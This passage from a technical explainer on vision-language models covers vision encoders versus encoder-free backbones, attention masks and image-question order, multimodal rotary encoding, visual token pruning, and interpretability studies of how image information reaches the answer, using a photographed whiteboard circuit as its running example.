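| Separate encoder, trained from scratch | Visual | 44.4% | 38.2% |
| No extra parameters, no encoder | – | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| Wider backbone, no encoder | All | 38.6% | 29.3% |
| Deeper backbone, no encoder | All | 38.7% | 26.3% |
| First 8 backbone layers | Visual | 45.0% | 36.0% |
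| First 8 backbone layers, separate branch | All | 42.3% | 30.8% |
| Last 8 backbone layers | Visual | 35.1% | 23.3% |

Removing the encoder lowered scores by 5.4 points on average and by 13 points on text and charts. A larger backbone didn't make up for the loss, although it did improve scores on text-only tests. The loss was less than one point on questions that depend heavily on knowledge, a group that includes the science diagrams of AI2D. There was no clear gap in another test, where models had to choose between two similar captions for a picture. For the whiteboard, the loss on text and charts is the more worrying result.

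More elaborate patch layers helped only under certain conditions. A four-layer design like Inkling's matched the encoder when it received 640 × 640-pixel images and the encoder received 224 × 224. The comparison was uneven, because the four-layer design received about eight times as many pixels. When both received 224 × 224 images, the four-layer design did worse than a plain linear layer.

The table's lower rows concern the third choice, whether vision needs its own network ahead of the backbone. Brown and colleagues moved the encoder's parameters into the backbone as extra feed-forward branches for visual tokens:

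h′ = h + F(h) + m · ΔF(h)

Here F is the ordinary feed-forward network, which all tokens use, and ΔF is the extra branch. The number m is 1 for a visual token and 0 for a text token, so text tokens go through F alone. The formula leaves out a normalization step. Branches in the first eight layers worked about as well as a separate encoder, but branches in the last eight layers were worse than having none. The researchers suspect that separate processing helps most while the visual vectors are still close to raw pixels.

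At every backbone size, the encoder-free design needed roughly three times as much compute to match the one with an encoder, while the version with early vision branches matched it without the extra compute. The same pattern appeared when the researchers added vision to a language model already trained on a trillion tokens of text. The early branches also shortened the time to the first word of an answer, because no encoder had to finish before the backbone could start.

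These models are small by current standards and were trained on small images, at 224 × 224 pixels in pretraining and 448 × 448 in the final tuning. The study gives no separate score for following wires or arrows, so it can't show which design is best at reading a diagram's structure.

Shukor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. They also trained both designs from scratch, but found that encoder-free models matched or slightly beat models with an encoder, mainly at smaller sizes. Brown and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the earlier study adjusted the encoder too slowly during training. The learning rate sets how far each update moves a network's numbers, and the highest of the several rates the study tried for the encoder was a tenth of the backbone's. When Brown and colleagues lowered the encoder's rate to a hundredth of the backbone's in a model with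 a 1-billion-parameter backbone, the model's score on image questions fell from 36.3% to 31.2%, almost level with the encoder-free model's 31.0%.

The second explanation is that the measurement hid most of the encoder's benefit. Shukor and colleagues averaged the error in predicting captions, ordinary text and documents that mix text with images, but an encoder can't improve the prediction of ordinary text, and it made little difference on the mixed documents. In one pair of models with the same average error, the encoder version was 4.8 points better at answering questions about images.

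Brown and colleagues also reproduced the earlier result. With the slow encoder and the original web captions, the encoder-free model predicted captions better at both sizes they tried. This makes their explanation fairly convincing, although they tested it with their own data and models rather than rerunning the 2025 experiments.

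## How attention works over one sequence of image and text tokens

Most current models, with or without a vision encoder, place visual tokens and text tokens in one sequence, and attention carries information from one position to another. If a model answers that R2 is 6 Ω because of what is on the board, attention has carried that information from the visual tokens to the text.

### Queries, keys and values

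A layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query determines which other tokens this token gathers information from. The key determines which queries the token matches, and the value is the information it passes on. The layer scores the match between one token's query and another's key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

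If the queries of all tokens form the rows of a matrix Q, and the keys and values form the rows of K and V, the whole step is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

Here d is the number of entries in a query vector. Dot products tend to grow with d, and dividing by √d offsets this. M is the mask, a table that holds 0 where one token may attend to another and minus infinity where it may not. For each row of scores, softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives nonnegative attention weights that add up to 1. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of 0. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values, which the layer uses to update the token's vector.

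A layer runs the calculation many times in parallel. Each run is called a head and has its own matrices and its own weights. Training doesn't assign roles to heads. One head might link a label to the nearest symbol and another might link the two ends of a wire, but real heads seldom have such clear roles.

### One total for image and text

In each head, softmax normalizes a text token's attention weights over visual and text tokens together. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on the text means less on the image.

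Suppose the model has written "R2 is" and is about to write the value. For simplicity, assume the query can attend to only five tokens. The visual token covering the 6 beside R2 scores 4, two other visual tokens score 1 each, and two text tokens score 2 and 1. In a blurred photo, the score of the token covering the 6 drops to 2 and the others stay the same.

| Token | Score, sharp photo | Weight | Score, blurred photo | Weight |
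|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual: the 6 beside R2 | 4 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Visual: a piece of wire | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Visual: blank board | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Text: "R2" | 2 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.32 |
| Text: "is" | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.12 |

The weight for the sharp photo is e⁴ = 54.6 divided by the row's total of 70.1. After the blur, the digit has the same weight as the best text token. The text's "R2" token gets three times as much weight as before, even though the text hasn't changed. In a real model, blur would also change the values, and many heads and layers would contribute, so the example shows only the arithmetic of a single head.

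Kuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Homogeneity of Vision and Text Tokens in Large Vision-and-Language Models*, show that the weighted average splits exactly into an image part and a text part. The image's share of the weight is

α = 1 / (1 + e^(S_text − S_image))

where S_image is the logarithm of the sum of e^score over all visual tokens, and S_text is the same for the text. In the example, the image's share is 0.86 for the sharp photo and 0.56 for the blurred one.

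The image can get a large share of the attention while the relevant part of it gets little. If the sharp photo had 1,000 other visual tokens instead of two, each with a score of 1, the image's share would exceed 0.99, but the weight on the digit would fall to 0.02. The digit would need a score of about 9.2 to get back to 0.78. A larger token budget preserves finer marks, but it also divides the same total weight among more tokens, so the model has to score relevant tokens further above irrelevant ones.

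Trained models don't always attend to the relevant parts of an image. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, found that answer tokens gave only a small fraction of their attention weight to visual tokens, and often little to the relevant ones. They added a second training loss that rewards attention to the right patches, and tested LLaVA-1.5 on counting how often a red and a blue line cross. The original model got 27.9% right. Ordinary fine-tuning on such images raised this to 49.1%, and adding the second loss raised it to at least 55%. The gain from the second loss is roughly 15 of about 240 test images, and LLaVA-1.5 is a 2023 model. Still, the result suggests that predicting the next token is a weak way to teach a model where to attend in a drawing.

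### Masks

In a text, the causal mask is essential. Without it, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Most multimodal models apply the same mask to the whole sequence, as Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, write out:

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

Here i is the position of the token that gathers information, and j is the position of the token it attends to. Visual tokens usually run row by row from the top left, so each one can attend only to itself, the tokens to its left in the same row, and the rows above. On the whiteboard, a token at the top of the circuit can't gather information from the return wire at the bottom. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) argues that this order suits text but makes no sense for visual tokens,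 which have no order in time.

A vision encoder reduces the problem because its patches have usually attended to one another in both directions before they reach the backbone. Models without an encoder lack this step, so the choice of mask probably matters more for them.

The alternative is a mask that is two-way within an image and causal elsewhere:

M(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, or if i and j are both visual tokens of the same image, and −∞ otherwise

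Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, trained LLaVA-style models with each mask and three encoders. They then trained a simple classifier to name what each visual token showed, such as wall or ceiling, from its vector inside the backbone. With the CLIP encoder, accuracy for the first patch was 14.35 percentage points higher under the two-way mask, but the gap shrank over later patches. A token evidently needs to attend to only a modest number of neighbours. The best score for labelling the whole picture rose by 0.42 points with CLIP and 0.32 with DINOv2, but by almost six with SigLIP.

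The effect on answers was mixed. With SigLIP, the two-way mask raised the score on TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, from 50.2 to 53.6. It lowered the score on VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photos, from 58.2 to 53.3. With CLIP, the TextVQA score hardly changed. Wu and colleagues give no separate result for diagrams, so their study doesn't show whether a two-way mask helps a model follow a wire that doubles back toward the top left.

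### Question before or after the photo

The causal mask also makes the order of photo and question matter. If the photo comes first, the mask blocks every visual token from attending to the question. The visual tokens' vectors are then the same whether the user asks for the current through R3 or the color of the marker, so software can store the processed image and reuse it for a second question. Only attention from the later text tokens can select the visual information relevant to each question.

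In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that models answer worse when the question comes before the image, even though this order lets the visual tokens take the question into account. They tested five open models with identical content in different orders. Two of their benchmarks, NaturalBench and Winoground, group similar images with questions or captions that are easy to confuse, and a group counts as correct only if the model gets every item in it right. The table gives the percentage of correct groups for two of the models, and the average prompt length for Qwen3-VL on NaturalBench.

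| Order | Qwen3-VL-8B, NaturalBench | Qwen3-VL-8B, Winoground | Gemma-3-27B, NaturalBench | Gemma-3-27B, Winoground | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, image | 27.0 | 22.3 | 23.2 | 21.3 | 2,370 |
| Image, question | 35.1 | 31.8 | 22.6 | 20.8 | 2,370 |
| Question, image, question | 35.0 | 37.5 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 2,398 |
| Image, question, image, question | 37.4 | 40.3 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 4,706 |

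Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B also did worse when the question came before the image, by 17.5 and 7.9 points on NaturalBench. With that order, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to every question. The order of a single question and image made no significant difference for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was the largest model in the test and the only one with two-way attention within images, and either could be the reason.

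When the question came first, it influenced the visual tokens, but the whole image then separated it from the answer, which caused the problem. The answer's attention to the question peaked across layers at 0.068 in this order, compared with 0.148 when the question came last. Tests that blocked attention support this explanation. Familiarity also matters, since models mostly train with the image first. Qwen3-VL scored 35.4% on NaturalBench when the image and question were repeated in the order question, image, question, image, two points lower than with the same content in the familiar order.

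When the prompt contains the image twice, each visual token in the second copy can attend to the question and to the entire first copy, which gives the model something like two-way attention over the image despite the causal mask. This nearly doubles the number of tokens. Repeating only the question adds about 1% more tokens, but it doesn't always improve results. On 2,000 questions with free-form answers, Qwen3-VL scored 83.4% with the question last and 82.1% with the question both before and after the image.

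Sending a photographed diagram before the question is a sensible default, but the evidence for it is indirect because Abhinandan and colleagues tested no diagram benchmark and no closed model. They also limited answers to 16 tokens in their main tests. The order may matter less when a model writes out a long solution, because it can restate the question as it goes.

### Positions in a line and in a grid

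Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention formula depends on a token's position. Swapping the 6 and the 12 beside the two parallel resistors would change the scores only if the tokens' vectors reflected the swap. Most current backbones therefore use rotary encoding to make the scores depend on position.

Rotary encoding treats a query or key as a list of pairs of numbers, and each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair, with q and k as the lengths of the two arrows, the contribution to the score is

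q · k · cos(φ + θ(mⱼ − mᵢ))

where φ is the angle between the arrows before turning, mᵢ and mⱼ are the positions, and θ is the speed of rotation for this pair. Only the difference between the positions matters, so two adjacent words have the same relation at the start of a text as at the end. Fast pairs distinguish close neighbours, and slow pairs distinguish distances of thousands of tokens.

This works well for text, which runs in a line. For a picture, software has to flatten the grid of visual tokens row by row. If the whiteboard photo has 126 tokens per row, the token to the right is one position away, but the token directly below is 126 positions away. The encoding therefore places two touching pieces of a vertical wire far apart. The last token of a row and the first of the next are one position apart, although they lie at opposite edges of the board. The distance between vertical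 neighbors also depends on the picture's width. It is 80 positions in a photo with 80 tokens per row, so the model can't learn a single distance for "directly below".

Flat positions can also favor one part of the picture. Kuo and colleagues point out that rotary encoding tends to lower the weight between distant tokens, so text after an image tends to give less weight to the start of the image. They removed positions from attention between text and image, gave the visual tokens learned positions instead, and let each visual token attend only to itself in the backbone. With the Mistral 7B language model, the score on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photos, rose from 61.8 to 64.4. They made all three changes at once, so this comparison can't show how much the position bias had lowered the score.

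Multimodal rotary encoding, or M-RoPE, gives every token three indices: time, height and width. Alibaba introduced it with Qwen2-VL. Each pair of numbers in the queries and keys uses one of the three indices, and the score becomes a sum:

score = (time part) + (height part) + (width part)

In M-RoPE, all visual tokens of a photo share one time index, while their height and width indices give their row and column. A token directly below another therefore differs from it by 1 in height and 0 in width, whatever the size of the picture. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) states that a text token's three indices are always equal, so M-RoPE treats a sentence the same way as ordinary rotary encoding does.

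M-RoPE also keeps position indices small when an image is large. Text after an image continues from the highest index used so far, as the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes. Suppose five text tokens with indices 0 to 4 come before a photo divided into a grid of 94 rows and 126 columns. The photo gets time index 5, height indices 5 to 98 and width indices 5 to 130, so the question after it starts at 131. With flat positions, the question would start at 11,849.

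In the original version, each of the three indices used its own block of pairs, and so its own range of rotation speeds. Qwen3-VL interleaves the pairs so that time, height and width each have both fast and slow ones. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* states a benefit for long videos but gives no separate result for diagrams.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much the height and width indices matter. In the trained Qwen3-VL-8B, they gave all visual tokens of an image the same indices when those tokens attended to one another. The model's accuracy at drawing a box around a described object fell from 86.1% to 5.3%, while its average on ten benchmarks of general visual understanding fell only from 78.4 to 74.1. When they instead removed the differences in position between a text token and the visual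 tokens, the scores hardly changed.

The collapse shows how much this model relies on the indices, but a model trained without them can do about as well on most of these tests. When the researchers trained 4-billion-parameter models with and without the indices between visual tokens, box accuracy was 86.4% with them and 85.9% without. The gap was larger when the box had to fit very closely, at 28.0% with them and 23.9% without. On the science diagrams of AI2D, the models scored 77.0 with the indices and 77.4 without, and on questions about scanned documents they scored 75.5 and 74.1. Presumably the vision encoder, which has its own position information, had already captured most of what these questions required. AI2D's multiple-choice questions don't separately test whether a model can follow lines. The study doesn't show what M-RoPE contributes to reading connections, or compare it with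 flat positions on that task.

### The cost of attention and the removal of visual tokens

In a sequence of n tokens, every head in every layer compares n queries with n keys, so the number of scores grows with n². The causal mask rules out about half of them, which leaves about 72 million scores per head and layer for a photo with 11,970 visual tokens and about 1.1 million for one with 1,500. Total computation grows less steeply than the number of scores because computation in the feed-forward networks grows only in proportion to n. While writing the answer, the model computes just one new row of scores per token, but it has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. This key-value cache grows in proportion to n.

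Much of a whiteboard photo is blank board, so one way to reduce computation is to discard the tokens for those areas. Lei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just MLPs*, compared six training-free methods for choosing which visual tokens to keep. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 80.1 on nine benchmarks with all its visual tokens, 63.8 to 74.2 with 20% of them, depending on the method, and at most 65.3 with 5%. On a video benchmark, keeping 20% cut the arithmetic to roughly a third, but the model ran only 1.13 to 1.25 times as fast. Lei and colleagues' own method keeps every visual token available to the text but replaces the backbone's processing of them with small networks. It used 18% of the arithmetic and averaged 74.4, also several points below the full model.

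Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report better results in *VisiPruner*, where they removed 53.9% of the arithmetic in LLaVA-1.5-7B with little loss on benchmarks that consist mostly of questions about ordinary photographs. They also warn against using attention weights to decide what to remove, because some visual tokens in early layers get high weights whatever the question is, even though the model doesn't need them.

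Removing visual tokens is riskiest when the answer depends on fine detail. When Liu, Choi and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the 10% of visual tokens with the highest attention in LLaVA-1.5, the TextVQA score fell by more than half. The other 90% mattered little. Reading text in an image depends on a few tokens, so a method that wrongly removes only those few can still lose the answer. Similarly, the dot that joins two wires in a circuit diagram may lie in a single token.

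*PACE* reports similar results. Its own 2-billion-parameter model, which has no encoder, improved from 80.8 to 83.1 on AI2D when only a quarter of the visual tokens were kept. But on the mathematical figures of MathVista its score fell from 55.7 to 50.3, and two other models without an encoder fell by 6 and 11 points. The method also checks that the tokens it keeps are spread over the picture, because selecting only the most prominent regions can leave large gaps. In a diagram, such a gap could remove the middle of a wire but leave both labelled ends. None of these papers tests whether a model can still trace connections after tokens are removed.

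### Layers with linear attention

Some recent models avoid the n² computation in most of their layers. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5, three of every four layers use linear attention, and the fourth uses ordinary attention, called full attention. The 4-billion-parameter version has 24 linear layers and 8 full ones. Only the full layers store keys and values for every token, so the key-value cache is about a quarter of its usual size, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training such models.

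A linear layer keeps a memory matrix S of fixed size and updates it token by token. Lei and colleagues give the rule that Qwen3.5 uses, called Gated DeltaNet:

S̄ = α · Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = S̄ + β · k(v − S̄ᵀk)ᵀ

The layer first scales down the old memory by a factor α. It then uses the new token's key k to look up the value already stored in the memory, subtracts that from the token's value v, and adds the difference to the memory, scaled by β. To read from the updated memory Sₜ, it multiplies the token's query by Sₜ. The work per token stays the same throughout the sequence, so the total work grows with the sequence length n instead of n².

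The toy example doesn't apply to these layers because they compute no softmax and so have no fixed total weight to distribute. They are limited instead by the size of their memory. If α and β are both 1 and k has length 1, the update replaces whatever the memory held under k, and looking up k then returns exactly v. Two resistor labels with very similar keys could therefore overwrite each other, whereas a full layer would keep a separate key and value for each. A linear layer also processes tokens strictly in order, so it can't use a two-way mask within the image.

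The full layers seem to make up for this. Lei and colleagues erased everything stored from the image in the memories of all 24 linear layers of Qwen3.5-4B before the text began, and scores on two general benchmarks fell only a little. Scores fell far more when they prevented the text from attending to visual tokens in just two of the eight full layers. The linear layers had still processed the visual tokens normally before the erasure, so they may contribute by refining the visual vectors that the full layers later use. They may also help the full layers search for information. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in text-only models that mix the two kinds of layer, linear attention helps build the query that full attention uses to look up information. Neither paper tested whether this holds for a question about a photographed circuit, where the information is a small mark among thousands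 of visual tokens.

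## How visual information reaches the answer inside the model

Researchers often use an attention map to illustrate which parts of a picture a model used. The map is a copy of the picture in which brighter areas mark the visual tokens that received more attention weight. If a model answers "6 Ω" and the map is bright around the 6 beside R2, the map alone can't show that the model read the value there.

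### What an attention map leaves out

A visual token's contribution to a head's output is its attention weight multiplied by its value vector, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds almost nothing. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found such tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The same few patches drew high weight whether the model was processing the word "knife" or "cup", and most of them showed background. These tokens, called attention sinks, have hidden-state vectors with extremely large numbers at two fixed positions, as does the token that marks the start of a text. Sinks may take up the weight that a head has to distribute even when nothing in the input is relevant.

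When Kang and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the visual sinks, the model's results hardly changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens lowered its results significantly. The researchers then moved 60% of the sinks' attention weight to other visual tokens, only in heads that concentrated on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA and from 58.2 to 58.6 on TextVQA. When they did the same in all heads, the model could no longer produce an answer.

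Weights are also a poor guide to which heads matter. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, had ten open models name the main object in photographs. Cutting off one head's access to the image usually made little difference, apparently because other heads compensated. The researchers therefore cut off many combinations of heads and fitted a linear formula to the score the model gave the right word:

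score = b + θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …

Here x is 1 if a head is intact and 0 if it is cut off, and θ is the head's estimated contribution. The formula fitted well, but a head with a high weight on the image did not necessarily contribute much.

Information also moves between tokens. After a few layers, the token for "R2" in the user's question may already hold information from the board. A later token that attends to "R2" then receives that visual information, even if its attention map shows little attention to the picture itself.

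### Blocking, patching and removing

To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it while it runs and measure how the answer changes.

Researchers can block attention between chosen pairs of tokens by masking it. If the answer changes when the text can't attend to the 6 beside R2, that connection mattered. But blocking can also produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and these may themselves change the answer. Kim and colleagues reduced this risk by substituting average values.

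Activation patching replaces some of a model's internal vectors (activations) with those from a run on another input. Suppose two photos differ only in the digit beside R2, a 6 in one and an 8 in the other. Researchers save the vectors of some tokens at one layer while the model processes the photo with the 8, then insert them at the same tokens and layer while it processes the photo with the 6. If the answer switches to 8, those tokens carried the digit's value at that layer.

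It is also possible to remove one kind of information from a vector and keep the rest. If the information lies along a direction u of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (h · u)u

With h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

All three methods require access to a model's internals. The experiments in this section therefore use open models, mostly with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The internals of the strongest closed models are unpublished, so it is unknown whether they work the same way.

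### From the image to the last position

A model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position of the prompt. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) studied how visual information reaches that position by blocking attention in four LLaVA models, one window of nine layers at a time. They used about 5,500 questions of six types about everyday photos, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and included only questions the models answered correctly.

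The most detailed results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image in roughly the first four layers lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average. Doing the same around layer 10 lowered it by about 21% for four of the six question types and by less for the other two. The early drop came mainly from blocking attention to patches outside the objects named in the question, and the later drop from blocking attention to patches showing those objects. The question tokens seem to receive general information about the image before details of the relevant objects.

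In the middle layers, the information passes from the question to the last position. Blocking this step lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the last position from attending directly to the image made almost no difference for most question types.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the last position's vector at every layer, a technique called the logit lens. The right answer's probability rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network. The later layers mostly capitalized the answer's first letter.

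Yin, Si and Wang likewise found in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs* (2025) that blocking attention from the question to the image reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance most in the first five layers. In deeper layers, visual tokens mainly exchanged information with one another.

Counting takes a more direct route in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) patched activations for 100 pairs of pictures that differed in their number of black dots. Patching the visual tokens strongly affected the answer before layer 15 of 28. From layer 15 on, that effect dropped sharply, and the effect of patching the last prompt token rose, peaking at layer 23. Patching the question tokens had a negligible effect at every layer. Under the logit lens, the correct number entered the ten most likely tokens somewhere between layers 19 and 26 and ranked first by layers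 27 and 28.

The difference from the LLaVA results could come from the model or the task. The dot question was always the same, whereas the LLaVA questions named different objects, so their tokens had more to select. The methods also differ, because blocking cuts off all information from the image while patching changes only the count. Kim and colleagues' results agree better with the counting study. In their test, information from the question reached the last few tokens of the prompt before visual information did.

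Che and colleagues also patched heads one at a time and classed 43 of the 784 as important for counting. This may be an undercount if other heads compensate, as Kim and colleagues found. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, with adjustments that directed attention to the objects and sharpened the important heads. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 84.8% on photorealistic synthetic images and from 58.8% to 64.2% on PixMo-Count, a set of real images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pictures, which used no knowledge of the model's heads, reached 79.8% and 61.7%, more than half of the improvement in each case.

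### Attention during a longer answer

A model writing a worked solution to the whiteboard circuit needs the image for some words but not others. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, measured how attention changes as a model writes an answer. They gave LLaVA-OneVision (0.5B and 7B) and Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) a photo of a fruit and an unrelated arithmetic puzzle. Each model had to name the fruit and then answer the puzzle, in two sentences with fixed wording.

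Attention to the image peaked when the model wrote the fruit's name and fell when it wrote the number. When the instructions reversed the order, the peaks reversed as well. When the model answered two questions about a chart, its attention to the image rose at each answer.

These are changes relative to each input part's average weight, which the researchers subtracted because the raw weights were misleading. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, the first token of the prompt received a weight of about 0.3, yet blocking it throughout the answer didn't lower accuracy.

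Gupta and colleagues tested whether the peaks mattered by blocking attention to the image at chosen moments. A narrow block affected only the token being written, which could still get visual information through the question or the earlier words of the answer. A full block stopped every token after the image from attending to it. The table shows how often the models named the fruit correctly.

| Block | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
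|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Narrow, at the fruit's name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Full, at the fruit's name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Full, at "The fruit in the image is" | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

The models needed the image when writing the fruit's name but not during the opening words. Accuracy under the full block stayed above zero partly because models guessed common fruits such as apples and bananas. The Qwen models sometimes corrected themselves a few words later, once the block had ended. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B often gave a noun from the puzzle as the fruit's name, for example writing that the fruit in the image was "money". It did so more often under the narrow block, which helps explain its unusually low score there.

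Attention to the instructions was critical at the transition from the fruit to the puzzle. When the researchers blocked it there, the share of LLaVA-OneVision-7B's responses that answered the puzzle at all fell from 83.9% to 0.2%.

The researchers also tried increasing attention in a test where a caption contradicted the photo about how two objects were placed, and the model had to report both versions. They boosted attention to the image at the first word of the spatial relation in the photo, and attention to the caption at the first word of the relation in the text. They increased attention about 11-fold for LLaVA-OneVision and 13-fold for Qwen2.5-VL.

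| Model | Both relations right, unchanged | Boost at the relevant word | Image boosted throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 21.3% | 49.8% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.5% | 37.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.7% | 53.4% | 16.1% |

More attention to the image is evidently not better in general. The answer's fixed format made the right moment easy to identify, but a free-form solution to a circuit problem would have no such marker.

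### Where text in an image becomes usable

The most relevant experiment for whiteboard labels is in *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026). Steinberg and Gal took 315 photos containing signs, labels or screens and made a copy of each with the text painted out. At every layer, they subtracted the model's vectors for the copy from those for the original and looked for the directions in which the differences varied most. In the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation.

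Steinberg and Gal then removed the main directions at one layer at a time and tested how well the model still read text in other photos. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell most at layer 18 of 36, by 69.6 percentage points. The largest drop was at layer 8 of 32 for Phi-4-multimodal and at layer 2 of 36 for InternVL3.5-4B. As a check, they repeated the procedure after painting out areas without text instead. Removing the resulting directions lowered reading accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

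These depths hold for text in everyday scenes, but they differ on other datasets. With the same directions, the most sensitive layer of Qwen3-VL-4B was layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on a set of infographics. InternVL's most sensitive layer moved from layer 2 to layer 17 on the infographics. These models may have no single place where they turn an image of text into usable text.

Steinberg and Gal suggest that DeepStack lets the Qwen models postpone this step, because the backbone's first layers are still receiving visual vectors. But all three of their DeepStack models belong to the Qwen3-VL family, so the cause could be something else about that family. Du and colleagues found that edits to Qwen3-VL's later entries changed no answers about color, which also gives some reason to doubt the DeepStack explanation.

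Removing the text directions had side effects on tasks that don't require reading. The table shows accuracy before and after, in percent.

| Model | Layers edited | Counting | Spatial relations | Questions about everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | 91.4 → 95.7 | 81.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 76.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | 90.2 → 93.1 | 82.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | 90.3 → 95.9 | 78.0 → 72.0 | 66.0 → 60.0 |
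| Phi-4-multimodal | 8 | 89.2 → 93.5 | 62.2 → 49.0 | 66.0 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | 78.9 → 69.2 | 69.2 → 25.0 | 64.0 → 42.0 |

Steinberg and Gal attribute the better counting to competition between information about text and other visual information for room in the vectors. The evidence for this is weak. They tried 14 edits on Qwen3-VL-4B, and the effects on counting ranged from a gain of 6.9 points to a loss of 18.5. The paper also lists inconsistent results for several of these edits. For one edit at layer 19, one listing gives a counting accuracy of 96.2%, a gain of 4.8 points, while another gives a gain of 0.2 points.

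The large losses in InternVL are easier to interpret. At layer 2, the directions that carry text apparently also carry much of what the model needs for other visual tasks. Text may be harder to separate from other visual information in diagrams, whatever the model, because the labels are part of the structure. Steinberg and Gal caution that their method is less reliable for dense documents, because painting out the text also disturbs the layout.

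### When the evidence is present but the answer is wrong

A model can misread a picture because its visual tokens lack the necessary detail, or because the backbone fails to use detail that is there. Either failure can occur even when the model attends to the right part of the image.

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) compared models' attention when they answered TextVQA questions correctly and incorrectly. To correct for attention sinks, they divided the attention weights for each question by the weights for a general request to describe the image. In most layers of each of the four models they examined, including LLaVA-1.5, the area containing the answer received clearly more of this relative attention than other areas of the same size. This was about equally true when the model answered incorrectly.

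Many of these errors were nevertheless due to missing detail. The models had attended to the right place, but the visual tokens there were too coarse. When the researchers cropped the picture around the answer by hand and added the enlarged crop to the input, accuracy on text covering less than 0.5% of the image rose from 39.4% to 70.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 65.8% to 75.6% in GPT-4o.

In other tests, multimodal models often scored near chance even though their encoders' vectors contained the information needed. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Hidden in plain sight*, using six visual tasks, one of which asks which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. They also used probes, which are simple readouts of internal vectors, to check whether this information was lost on the way through the model. The probes were about as accurate at every layer as on the encoder's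 output. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how the language model uses the visual vectors. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports a similar gap between the encoder's information and the model's answers for two simple kinds of drawing, pairs of circles and line charts.

Probes can overstate how much visual information a model is able to use. Researchers usually train a probe on labelled examples of a single task, so it may extract information in a form the backbone never learned to use. Che and colleagues note that a probe can count simple synthetic objects with over 99% accuracy before the backbone has processed the picture.

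Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to allow for such mistakes. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photos. Their probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens covering an object. For a yellow car, it checks at each layer whether "yellow" ranks above other colors and whether the tokens also indicate a car. Because the image comes first, these tokens contain no information from the question.

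The probe found the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Some of these detections could be false, so the researchers also ran the probe on pictures in which they had made the evidence harder to detect, for instance by blurring the object. This gives a lower bound:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share not detected in the original pictures) / (share not detected in the degraded pictures)

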